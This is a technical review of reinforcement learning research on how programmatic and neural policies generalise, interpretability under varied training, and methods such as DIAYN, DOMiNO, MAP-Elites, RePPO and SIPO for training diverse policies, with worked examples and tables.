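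| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

A network can evidently cope with new tracks if its reward encourages cautious driving. After training on Aalborg, the cautious networks that learned to complete a lap were faster than the programs on all three tracks. But only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete a lap of G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 did so on Aalborg. About a third of the 30 networks that started on G-Track-1 could finish G-Track-2. The figures for the programs and the original networks come from three training runs each, which is too few to say how reliable either method is.

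Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that faster NDPS programs, if the search found them, would crash on new tracks. They did not test this. A test would be valuable because it would show whether programs lose their advantage when they drive as aggressively as the original networks.

### A robot with very few inputs

LEAPS, a 2021 method, searches for programs that control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The programs can check only a few conditions, such as whether the cell ahead is clear or whether the current cell has a marker. The original study trained programs and networks on 8-by-8 or 12-by-12 grids, then tested them on 100-by-100 grids. The programs did better, but one of the networks had to process the whole grid.

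Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the same few inputs as the programs, along with its own last action. The last action is necessary because the robot can get identical answers while going up a staircase and while coming down. If it knows which way it has just moved, it can keep going. Average returns in the 100-by-100 worlds, where 1 is a perfect result, were:

| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with memory and few inputs | Simple network with few inputs and its last action |
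|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Having few inputs helps in the maze because the robot can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid can base its actions on details that change when the grid grows. But the network with memory also saw only the nearby cells, and it often failed even on the small grids. Rajabpour and colleagues attribute this to its more complicated design, which is harder to train.

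Harvester may need more information than these inputs provide. On the small grid, the simple network scored 0.59 and the programs 0.45, while the network given all the information scored 0.90. None of them succeeded on the large grid.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The results for the other three methods come from the original study, while Rajabpour and colleagues tried many training settings for their own network. In three of the tasks, they also trained it on every possible placement of the robot and its goal, which may have helped it succeed.

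### Parking, and a maze that needs a map

The third re-examined task is to drive out of a parking space between two cars. The programs are state machines, which switch between a few fixed actions. One drives the car forward and left until it gets too close to the car in front, backs up to the right, and repeats this until the car can leave. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test.

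The networks solved 86% of the training situations but only 18% of the test situations, while the programs fell from 26% to 16%. The programs lost less mainly because they had learned less in the first place, and the networks were still slightly ahead on the test. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test situations, compared with none of 15 networks. That difference could easily be luck. If each network had the same 2-in-30 chance, none of the 15 would solve all 100 about 36% of the time.

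The experiments separate three possible explanations for the programs' success: caution, fewer inputs and the form of the policy. In the racing task, changing the reward was enough to let networks finish new tracks, which points to caution. In Karel, the gain came from giving a simple network fewer inputs. The form of the policy can therefore explain little of the programs' success in either task, although programs might still have a slight advantage in parking. A programming language often limits a policy to a few relevant inputs, and a developer can do the same for a network, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they hid the opponent from their Pong agents.

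Rajabpour and colleagues nevertheless believe that programs have an advantage that the usual tests don't reveal. They recommend tasks that need a stack or a queue, two standard ways to keep an ordered list of things to return to. Networks can represent these structures in theory but struggle to learn them from data.

They propose a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works and the robot has to remember where it has been. A network with memory averaged 0.09 on 20-by-20 mazes and 0.11 on 100-by-100 mazes. To write the programs, they used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves code. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores all positions one step away, then all positions two steps away, and so on. This program scored 1.00 on both maze sizes.

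This comparison has the same flaw the paper finds in earlier work. The winning program reads the position of every wall and the goal, then plans the whole route before the robot moves, even though the paper describes the task as one where the robot senses only the cells around it. Breadth-first search also appears in many programming textbooks, so the language model probably did not have to discover it. The experiment does show that a program can express a rule that works at any size, which is an important strength. However, a fair test would give the network the same map.

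### Does varied training make a network easier to understand?

Instead of using a policy that people can read, researchers can train a network so that its internal features become understandable. A feature is a pattern that part of the network responds to, such as the presence of a coin.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that played CoinRun. The network estimates its chance of completing the level, and the researchers traced which parts of the picture raised or lowered that estimate. In one layer, they found features that matched coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

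To check this, they edited the weights so that the network ignored the buzzsaw feature. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, the figure was 32.20%. The feature was therefore important, but the network had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

The researchers could find understandable features only when the network had trained on many of CoinRun's random levels. They proposed that such features tend to arise if, and only if, training is varied enough at the same level of abstraction, and called this the diversity hypothesis. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the understandable features were about objects. The game has simple rules and few visual patterns, and the layers that seemed to handle them were much harder to interpret.

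The proposed reason is that a network with few levels can memorise them, while one with many levels has to detect things that recur. Hilton and colleagues tested this by training two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight features made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
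|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed over 99% of its training levels, so the training score did not show these differences. One of the networks trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time was left in each level, and its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

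The trend is clear, but the judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped collecting ratings once they thought the trend was clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the networks got better at unseen levels without becoming easier to interpret.

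An understandable feature can still leave the agent's goal unclear. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the network's value estimate should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same result in training, but the results would differ if someone moved the coin, as Langosco and colleagues did.

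### Evidence from other networks

An earlier study, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019), partly supports the hypothesis. In it, simulated robot arms learned to reach a target, with or without random changes to colours and textures during training. Networks trained with these changes focused more on relevant objects, such as the arm and the target, and the patterns they detected had more spatial structure. However, patterns with more structure are not necessarily easier to understand, and the parts of the networks closest to the final action remained largely uninterpretable.

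Varied training also lowered one robot's success rate in the simulator's ordinary colours to 65%, compared with 99.5% without it. The robot's network received only camera images and had adapted to the random colours. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports a similar trade-off in games with several agents, where varied levels improved generalisation but sometimes reduced performance on the training levels.

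*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) reports a later and less favourable result. Filan trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun, using data from thousands of episodes on varied levels. The networks were accurate on similar data, but they predicted almost no reward when Filan edited pictures so that the agent jumped up to a coin above it. They also predicted substantial rewards for pictures of random dots. Probes found only an imprecise representation of the distance between agent and coin.

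These networks predict reward and do not choose actions, so the result does not directly test the hypothesis. The result may even be consistent with the hypothesis, because the levels vary in many ways but a coin normally sits on the ground at the end, so training gave the networks little reason to recognise one in mid-air. Filan also tried to reveal features by generating pictures that produced a high predicted reward. This kind of method had given Hilton and colleagues only clouds of colour, even for a network with understandable features, so the edited pictures and the probes are stronger evidence than the generated pictures.

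Experiments on much smaller networks outside reinforcement learning show how the proposed mechanism could work. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* describes simple networks that store individual examples when they have little data and general features when they have a lot. In a follow-up note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan report memorisation with up to about 1,000 examples and general features with more than about 10,000. They could not determine what the networks were doing between those sizes.

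## How are many good but different policies found?

A single policy may fail after a change, even if it is readable or its training was varied. Many researchers therefore train a population of policies, hoping that at least one will still work. The simplest way is to train the same kind of network several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix its starting weights and other chance events in training. Each policy takes a full training run, but this approach does not sacrifice reward for variety or require researchers to decide in advance which differences matter. It is therefore the baseline that methods designed to produce variety have to beat.

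### Thirty-two training runs, one way of running

Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety new seeds provide. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train 32 policies separately on each of four simulated walking and running tasks. They described each policy by the fraction of time each foot spends on the ground, and summarised the population with the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of distinct behaviours in it. The score is 1 if all 32 policies have the same description and 32 if their descriptions are all far apart. A population of two policies with a similarity of 0.5 would score about 1.75.

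On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs forwards, the 32 policies scored 1.04. The highest score on the other three tasks was 1.28. So 32 training runs produced practically one gait per task, although the policies may have differed in ways that foot contact doesn't capture.

Training with new random seeds helps more when a task has equally good solutions. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, eight separately trained policies scored 2.30 because some cleared the left half of the maze first and others the right half, and the game rewards both equally.

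### Rewarding a policy for being identifiable

If a program can identify which policy is acting from the states it visits, that is evidence that the policies behave differently. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a reward. Its method, DIAYN, trains one network to carry out a fixed number of "skills". At the start of each episode, DIAYN draws a skill z at random and gives it to the network as an extra input. Training does not use the task's own reward.

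The objective starts from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the states S and the skill Z, it is

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing a state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Eysenbach and colleagues also wanted the actions A to be as random as possible, and they wanted skills to differ in the states they reach, since an observer can't see how hard a robot grips a cup that doesn't move. The full objective is therefore

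I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

The last term equals H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z), so H(A|S) cancels and leaves

H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

Drawing the skills with equal probability makes H(Z) as large as it can be. An existing training algorithm that favours random actions takes care of H(A|S,Z). The middle term, −H(Z|S), is the average of log p(z|s), where p(z|s) is the probability that skill z is running, given state s. Computing this exactly would require going through every state and skill. DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate it instead. Using the estimate q(z|s) can only lower the objective, so raising the estimated value still raises a lower bound on the true one. The reward at each step is

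r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If a state doesn't help the discriminator identify the skill, the reward is log(0.25/0.25) = 0. If the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is about 1.28, and the maximum is about 1.39. The skills and the discriminator improve together, since both score better when the skills are easier to tell apart.

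DIAYN found several ways to solve MountainCar without receiving the task's reward. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, but also to do flips and fall over. Falling over earns a good reward under DIAYN because it is easy to recognise. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but none of its skills walked in a straight line. A developer still has to look for a skill that suits the task and usually train it further. Starting from the best skill made this training faster, although the comparison did not count the steps spent learning the skills.

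The skills may also differ only in trivial ways. Once the discriminator is 99% sure, moving two skills further apart can add only about 0.01 to the reward at each step. *Trajectory First* reports a case in robot manipulation where the discriminator learned to recognise skills by the robot's joint angles as the robot waved its arm in the air, without moving the object it was supposed to move.

Mutual information is also an average over the population, so it can be high even when two skills are identical. Suppose two of four skills visit the same states, and each of the other two visits states that no other skill does. Half the time, the state could have come from either of two skills, but the mutual information is still 75% of its maximum. *DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares each policy with the one most similar to it. It also brings back the task's reward. While the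 policies are too similar, it trains them only to differ. Once they differ enough, it adds the task reward, and it keeps rewarding further difference only if the return is above a target.

### Setting a floor under the return

Diverse Successive Policies, a method from Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, sets such a target as a formal constraint. The problem is to choose a set of policies that will

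maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ), subject to v(πᵢ) ≥ α·v* for every policy

where v(πᵢ) is the policy's average task reward, v* is the best achievable, and α is a number such as 0.9. Every member has to be near-optimal, so falling over is no longer an option when the task is to stand.

The measure of diversity here is based on successor features. A person picks some features φ of each situation, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. A policy's successor features ψ are the long-run averages of these features over the situations it visits. A common variant gives later situations less weight. If the features mark which state the agent is in, ψ is the state occupancy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's average reward is the same weighted sum of ψ.

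For the routes across the 5-by-5 grid, the two features can be the column and row numbers, each running from 0 to 4. The route along the top edge then has an average position of (2.89, 1.11), and the other edge route has (1.11, 2.89). The squared distance between these averages is 6.32, compared with only 0.40 for the two zigzags. Such a measure therefore correctly rates the edge routes as more different, although the zigzags differ in more of their actions.

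It can also miss a large difference. One route goes right twice, down four times and right twice. Another goes down twice, right four times and down twice. They share only the start, the centre and the goal, but both have an average position of (2, 2), so the measured distance between them is zero. A separate feature for each cell would reveal the difference.

Diverse Successive Policies builds its set one policy at a time:

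1. Train a policy on the task reward alone, and use its average reward as v*.
2. Turn the successor features of the existing policies into a diversity reward, which is higher in situations unlike those they usually visit.
3. Train a new policy to maximise this reward while keeping its task reward above α·v*.
4. Measure the new policy's successor features, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

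A simulated dog learned several ways to stand on three legs when training included a diversity reward. Without that reward, every policy stood on four. Diversity was judged only by eye, from videos and composite pictures.

### How DOMiNO switches between reward and difference

Training policies one after another is slow. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train the whole set at once, with a single network that receives the policy's number as an input. Policy i gets the diversity reward

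r_d = φ(s,a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where j is the policy whose successor features are closest to its own. If policy i keeps its left foot higher than policy j does, it earns more for raising that foot further. One policy receives only the task reward r_e, and its average serves as the estimate of v*. Each of the others receives a blend:

r = w·r_e + (1 − w)·r_d

The weight w depends on a Lagrange multiplier, a number that training adjusts to enforce the constraint. w falls when a policy's average task reward is above the floor, so that difference counts for more, and rises when the average is below it.

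Suppose the best policy averages 1.0 per step and α is 0.9. Standing on both feet gives a task reward of 1.0 and a diversity reward of 0.1. Standing on one leg gives 0.8 and 0.3. The blended rewards are:

| Weight w | Both feet | One leg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.496 | 0.520 |
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0.56 | 0.604 | 0.580 |

A policy that always stands on both feet averages 1.0, so w falls. Once w drops below 0.5, standing on one leg pays more. But a policy that does only this averages 0.8, which is under the floor, so w rises again. If the policy spends half its time in each stance, it averages exactly 0.9 and the weight can settle. (In real training the diversity rewards shift too, because the other policies are also changing.)

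A fixed weight would not reliably find this mixture, because any weight above 0.5 makes it best to stand on both feet all the time, and any weight below 0.5 makes it best to stand on one leg. In Zahavy and colleagues' experiments, too, fixed weights produced either sets of policies with no variety or sets with little reward. The example also fits their view that the method's policies tend to settle close to the reward floor, so someone who allows a 10% loss should expect to lose most of that 10%.

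The mathematical guarantees for this kind of training don't cover DOMiNO, because maximising distance is not a convex problem, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments. With α at 0.9, DOMiNO found ten ways for a simulated two-legged walker to stand, including balancing on either leg, spreading its legs and stamping. Lowering α usually gave more variety, but not always when the task was to walk. The researchers suspect that "half walking" is less stable and leaves fewer options.

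### Ten policies in altered conditions

Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether the set of policies was useful when conditions changed after training. They trained on the normal walker and then altered its body or physics in four ways, each at several strengths. In a fifth test, they repeatedly switched off two joints for short periods. After each change, they ran every policy for ten episodes, picked the one with the highest reward, and evaluated it over 40 more. They compared the selected policy with a single policy trained only on the task reward.

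DOMiNO's chosen policy did about as well as the single policy after small changes and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward after large ones. Trying ten policies and keeping the best could be an advantage in itself, so the researchers also trained a set of ten without a diversity reward. That set did about as well as the single policy, which is strong evidence that the gain came from the differences between DOMiNO's policies.

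The ratios can overstate the benefit, because every method's reward fell as the changes grew, and twice a low reward may still be low. On another walker, trained on flat ground, the set of policies helped with stumps and pits but not with stairs, and the drop in performance was still large. Choosing a policy also took 100 trial episodes in the altered conditions, though about 30 were enough to beat the single policy. The robot must still be able to measure its reward in each trial, and a robot that might break in a fall may not complete 30 trials.

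SMERL, an earlier method that adds a fixed amount of diversity reward once a policy is good enough, performed about as well when its extra setting was chosen well. But the setting that looked best before the changes was not the best after them.

### When every policy presses the button with the same elbow

DOMiNO's policies start out alike and change in small steps, so they can reach different ways of doing the task only if the behaviours in between are also good. For example, a walker can shift its weight gradually from two legs to one, but a robot arm that pushes a button with its hand can't gradually switch to using its elbow, because in between it would miss the button.

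*Trajectory First* examined this problem in four tasks: steering a rod through a maze, pushing a cube, flipping a cube and pressing a button. In the button task, DOMiNO's policies from one training run often all used the same part of the robot, and with a different seed they would all use another part. The experiments compared the new method with DOMiNO, DIAYN and random noise in the network's weights, but not with separately trained policies. That simple baseline might well have done best in the button task, since five separate runs could have found policies that used several different parts.

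The proposed remedy searches over whole movements before training any policy. A movement is a smooth curve through a few control points, and the curve fixes the robot's actions from start to finish. An evolutionary search varies the control points to find a set of movements that are far apart but all earn a high return. Changing one control point alters a long stretch of the movement, so the search can jump from using the hand to using the elbow without passing through the movements in between that fail.

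A fixed movement can't react if the cube slips, so the second stage trains policies that choose each action from the current state. Half of every training batch comes from the better movements found in the search and half from the policies' own recent attempts. Policies trained on the movements without a diversity reward became alike again, so the second stage keeps DOMiNO's reward. It also uses a steadier estimate of v*, the highest value any policy in the set has reached so far, and this estimate improved plain DOMiNO as well.

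With the same total number of simulated steps, the method produced about 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest baseline at similar task performance. Under a much larger collision penalty, DOMiNO's robots stopped touching the button, while all the policies from the new method still pressed it. A person had to choose the features for each task, such as the contact forces between the button and different parts of the robot, so that using another body part counted as different.

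### Keeping the best policy of each kind

Quality-diversity methods usually keep an archive. The best-known one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The user picks a measure of performance and a few behaviour descriptors, and divides the range of each descriptor into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. Each cell holds the best policy found so far with that kind of behaviour. The algorithm then works as follows:

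1. Create some random policies, run each one, and measure its performance and descriptors.
2. Put each policy in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a randomly altered copy of its policy, or combine it with another.
4. Run the new policy and find its cell.
5. Store it if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 3.

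Take a two-legged robot whose descriptors are the fractions of time that its left and right feet touch the ground, with three intervals each. After a few rounds the archive might hold these speeds, in metres per second:

| | Left foot: under 1/3 | Left foot: 1/3 to 2/3 | Left foot: over 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right foot: under 1/3 | empty | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Right foot: 1/3 to 2/3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | empty |
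| Right foot: over 2/3 | empty | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A new policy with descriptors (0.2, 0.8) and a speed of 0.6 goes into the empty cell at the bottom left. A second, with descriptors (0.5, 0.6), runs at 2.1, but the algorithm discards this new policy because its cell already holds one that runs at 2.4. A third, with descriptors (0.9, 0.1), runs at 0.7 and replaces the policy in its cell, which runs at 0.5. Because the algorithm compares policies only within a cell, it keeps the two slow policies and discards one that is faster than almost every policy in the archive.

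An archive deliberately makes each policy compete only with others of its kind, so it may keep policies with low return. These can still be useful, because a slow hop may turn out to be one small change away from a fast one that a search for speed alone would never have reached. An empty cell in the archive may mean that the behaviour is physically impossible or that the search failed to find it.

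The number of cells in the grid grows quickly with the number of descriptors. If each descriptor is divided into ten intervals, two descriptors give 100 cells and four give 10,000. Dividing the space into irregular regions instead lets the user fix the number of cells, though each region then covers more kinds of behaviour. The search also needs many trial runs. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, tried to reduce this number by using the fact that good solutions tend to have a lot in common, even when they behave very differently.

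### Adding policy gradients to the archive

Random changes work badly on large networks. The policies in the comparison by Hedayatian and colleagues have 16,384 weights between their two hidden layers alone, and a random change to all of them is unlikely to make the robot run better. A policy gradient estimates, from recorded experience, how to change each weight to increase the return.

PGA-ME, introduced in 2021, makes half of its new policies by random variation and half by applying a series of gradient steps to a stored policy. The random variation keeps the search from settling on the policies with the highest return. The gradient steps raise return but don't aim at any particular cell, so later methods such as DCRL-ME (2025) also give a target descriptor to the network that estimates returns. The gradient can then improve a policy while steering it towards a chosen kind of behaviour.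 PPGA computes one gradient for return and one for each descriptor, then uses an evolutionary search to decide how to combine them.

Archive methods do much better on hard tasks when they use gradients. On Humanoid, where a simulated human body has to move forwards, an archive method without gradients reached a best return of 576. PGA-ME, DCRL-ME and PPGA, which use gradients, reached best returns of 4,961, 7,594 and 9,907.

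In *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give each policy in the archive its own pattern of removed network connections, its own estimator of returns and its own record of experience, so that policies learn under different conditions and not just from different starting points. They report better archives on standard robot tasks. Their method also counts differences in network structure as novelty, although policies with different structures can behave alike.

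### A small population that pushes itself apart

RePPO, the method that Hedayatian and colleagues propose, drops the archive and trains a small population together with PPO. It starts from an objective that adds up the policies' returns f and subtracts a penalty for every pair that behaves alike:

S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

The second sum runs over all pairs, b stands for a policy's behaviour descriptors, and ℓ sets how far apart two policies must be before the penalty fades. Two identical policies, each with a return of 100, score 200 − 100 = 100, the same as one alone. Two policies with the same returns but a distance of ℓ between them score about 163, and at 2ℓ they score about 198.

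If the descriptors are sums or averages of something measurable at each step, such as whether a foot is on the ground, improving S is the same as ordinary training with an altered reward. Each policy gets the task reward plus a bonus or penalty for each foot contact, depending on its neighbours' descriptors. For example, a policy whose neighbours all run on their front foot gets a bonus for using its back foot.

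The exact formula failed in practice. In tests on Humanoid, its best policy reached a return of only 282. The formula also changes the weight on the task reward. For N identical policies, that weight is 1 − (N − 1)/2, which is negative when N is four or more. Many policies are still alike early in training, so the formula would reward them for earning lower returns. RePPO keeps the weight at 1 and limits how strongly it pushes policies apart, so it no longer follows the objective exactly.

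The table compares 32 policies trained with RePPO, 32 trained separately and the DCRL-ME archive, all with about two billion simulated steps in total. "Kinds" is the Vendi Score.

| Task | Separate: mean return | Separate: kinds | RePPO: mean return | RePPO: kinds | DCRL-ME: mean return | DCRL-ME: kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,683 | 1.10 | 3,011 | 1.82 | 1,174 | 2.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,125 | 1.04 | 4,419 | 6.02 | 4,471 | 5.55 |
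| Humanoid | 6,744 | 1.28 | 6,130 | 6.38 | 4,263 | 3.27 |
| Walker2D | 6,191 | 1.15 | 4,035 | 4.59 | 3,214 | 5.21 |

On Humanoid, RePPO finds about five times as many kinds of gait with a 9% lower mean return, which seems a good tradeoff. On HalfCheetah, the mean return is 52% lower. The best member of each RePPO population stays within about 6% of the best separately trained policy, so the loss is in the other members, which a person would turn to if the best one failed.

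The averages also exclude policies that earned less than 10% of the best return found on the task, or less than 25% on Ant, where only 12 of RePPO's 32 policies remained. These thresholds are far below DOMiNO's floor of 90%, so many of the policies in the table are not near-optimal by DOMiNO's standard.

Training for variety sometimes finds a better policy. In the submarine game Seaquest, every separately trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO's populations spread out over different depths, and in four of five runs the best policy stayed just below the surface. RePPO's best scores averaged 3,382, compared with 1,907 for separate training. Mouret and Clune had similarly claimed that exploring many kinds of behaviour with an archive often leads to a better best solution. On the four robot tasks, this held only for PPGA's archive on Humanoid.

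### What the variety costs

| Method | Training | What a person has to choose | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | One full run per policy | Number of policies | None |
| DIAYN | One network for all skills, then more training for the task | Number of skills | No limit, since training ignores the task |
| Diverse Successive Policies | One run after another | Features and the floor α | Up to the allowed loss, if training meets the floor |
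| DOMiNO | One network for the whole set | Features and the floor α | Probably most of the allowed loss |
| *Trajectory First* | A search over movements, then one network | Features and the floor α | Up to the allowed loss, if training meets the floor |
| Archive with gradients (DCRL-ME) | About two billion steps for up to 1,024 policies | Descriptors and number of cells | 37% to 68% of the mean return on the four robot tasks |
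| RePPO | About two billion steps for 32 policies | Descriptors that add up over steps, and the strength of the push | 9% to 52% of the mean return on the same tasks |

Training all the policies together can save a lot of time. On two cooperative tasks with several solutions, only DGPO, which trains its policies together, and an older method with separate training stages found every solution. DGPO converged more than 1.7 times faster on the easy task and 15 times faster on the hard one.

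The effect of the choice of features or descriptors is harder to measure, because a poor choice can produce a high diversity score and a population of useless policies. On Ant, many of the archived policies that Hedayatian and colleagues inspected stood nearly still. They filled separate cells by holding different legs off the ground, and they received enough reward for staying upright to pass the 10% threshold, so the researchers raised the threshold to 25% for that task.

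## When are the differences ones that a person can recognise?

Whether a population contains strategies that a person can recognise depends heavily on how the training method measures difference. Many of the archived ants that Hedayatian and colleagues inspected were standing nearly still with different legs in the air. Their descriptors varied, but a viewer would probably have said that they were all doing the same thing. Fu and colleagues designed State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization (SIPO) to address this problem by comparing policies by the distance between the states they reach.

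### Actions, overlap and distance

There are three common ways to measure how much two policies differ. The first compares the actions they choose. The second compares how often they visit each state (their state occupancy). The third, used in SIPO, also accounts for how far apart those states are.

Fu and colleagues tried several measures on the 5-by-5 grid with its 70 shortest routes. Two of these routes stay close to the diagonal and keep crossing each other, while another follows the boundary. They assume that people would find the two diagonal routes similar and the boundary route different. This seems right, but they relied on their own intuition and did not survey anyone.

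| Measure | Two diagonal routes (look alike) | Diagonal and boundary routes (look different) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions: KL divergence | infinite | infinite |
| Actions: Jensen–Shannon divergence over whole routes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Actions: share of decisions that differ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Actions: distance between lists of actions | 2.6 | 1 |
| States: distance between lists of positions | 2.8 | 4.9 |
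| States: earth mover's distance | 5.7 | 11.3 |

KL divergence and its Jensen–Shannon version give both pairs the same value. KL divergence becomes infinite when one policy takes an action that the other never takes in that state, and the Jensen–Shannon version reaches its maximum for any two fixed routes that are not identical. The other two action measures rank the pairs in the wrong order, because the diagonal routes repeatedly meet at states where their moves differ.

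The earth mover's distance treats the seven cells between start and goal on each route as seven piles of earth. It is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance moved. The two diagonal routes share three of their seven cells, so those piles do not move. Each of the other four moves to a diagonally neighbouring cell, a distance of √2, so the total is 4√2 ≈ 5.7. Turning the diagonal route into the boundary route takes as much work as eight such moves, or 11.3.

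State occupancy has a different weakness. It shows whether two policies visit the same states, but not how close their states are. In another comparison on the grid, the boundary route shares no cells between start and goal with either of two other routes, so a measure of overlap rates both as equally different from it, even though one also tends to stay near the upper boundary. Similarly, two robots that walk along parallel lines a centimetre apart may share no positions, just like two robots that walk ten metres apart.

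In general form, the proposed measure is

D(πᵢ, πⱼ) = E[g(d(s, s′))]

where s is a state that one policy visits, s′ is a state that the other visits, d is the distance between them, and g is a function that rescales it. E stands for the average over a chosen way of pairing up the states. Because the measure compares individual states before it averages, it can pick up differences that disappear in a policy's average position. For example, it can tell apart two routes that cross only at the centre of the grid but have the same average position.

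### The footballer who does nothing

The weakness of action measures becomes more serious with several players. Fu and colleagues give an example from Google Research Football, a simulated football game, in which one player stands far behind the attack and takes no part in it. If that player's policy outputs random actions that have no effect on play, an action measure will show a large difference between two teams that attack in exactly the same way. If training rewards this kind of difference, a team can earn the reward by randomising the idle player's actions without changing its tactics. A developer could alter the reward to exclude idle actions, but would have to do so again for each new game.

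State distance ignores actions that change nothing, but it can mislead in a similar way. If the idle player walks to a different corner of the pitch, the measure counts that as a difference. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a state may include many features unrelated to behaviour, and their remedy is to select the relevant ones. For football, they used the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. So although they describe SIPO as working without domain-specific knowledge, a person still chose which features to count.

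The choice of input features may not need to be very precise. In a task with three attackers, SIPO's usual input was 18 numbers. It found just as many strategies when the researchers gave it the full set of 115 features, or when they added 18 numbers of random noise to the usual input.

### Training one policy at a time

SIPO trains its policies in sequence. The first only maximises return. Each later policy maximises return on condition that it stays at least a distance δ from every earlier one:

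maximise J(πᵢ), subject to D(πᵢ, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every earlier policy πⱼ

where J is the expected return. DOMiNO has this the other way round, with a floor under the return and difference as the thing to maximise. SIPO therefore guarantees nothing about the return of its later policies, and Fu and colleagues say that they fully accept sub-optimal strategies.

To enforce the condition, SIPO gives the new policy an extra reward for visiting states far from those of each earlier policy. The weight on that reward rises while the two policies are too close and falls once they are far enough apart. The researchers tried two versions of the reward. The simpler one uses a kernel, a formula for similarity that fades with distance. For each state s it gives the average of

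−exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2σ²)

over the states s′ that the earlier policy visited. With their usual setting of σ² = 0.02, the penalty is 0.78 for a state 0.1 away from an old one and only 0.02 for a state 0.4 away. The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, another name for the earth mover's distance. It trains a small network to give high scores to the new policy's states and low scores to the old policy's, and rewards the new policy for states that score above the old policy's average.

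Training in sequence is greedy, since the first policy takes the best spot without regard to what it leaves for the rest. Suppose that policies lie along a line, that the two policies in a population must be at least 2 apart, and that four are worth considering:

| Position on the line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

A method that chooses both policies together picks positions 0 and 2, for a total return of 18. The sequential method first picks position 1, because it has the highest return. The only policy far enough away is then at position 3, so the total is 11. If the required distance is only 1, the sequential method can pick position 0 after position 1, for a total of 19.

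Fu and colleagues prove that with the required distance cut from δ to δ/2, the sequential method's total return is always at least as high as the joint method's with the full distance. They rank the joint method's policies from best to worst and suppose that in round N the sequential method chooses a policy worse than the Nth. It would have chosen any of the first N policies instead if it could, so all N must have been forbidden because each was closer than δ/2 to one of the N − 1 policies already chosen. Two of the N must then have been that close to the same chosen policy, and therefore less than δ apart, which the joint method does not allow.

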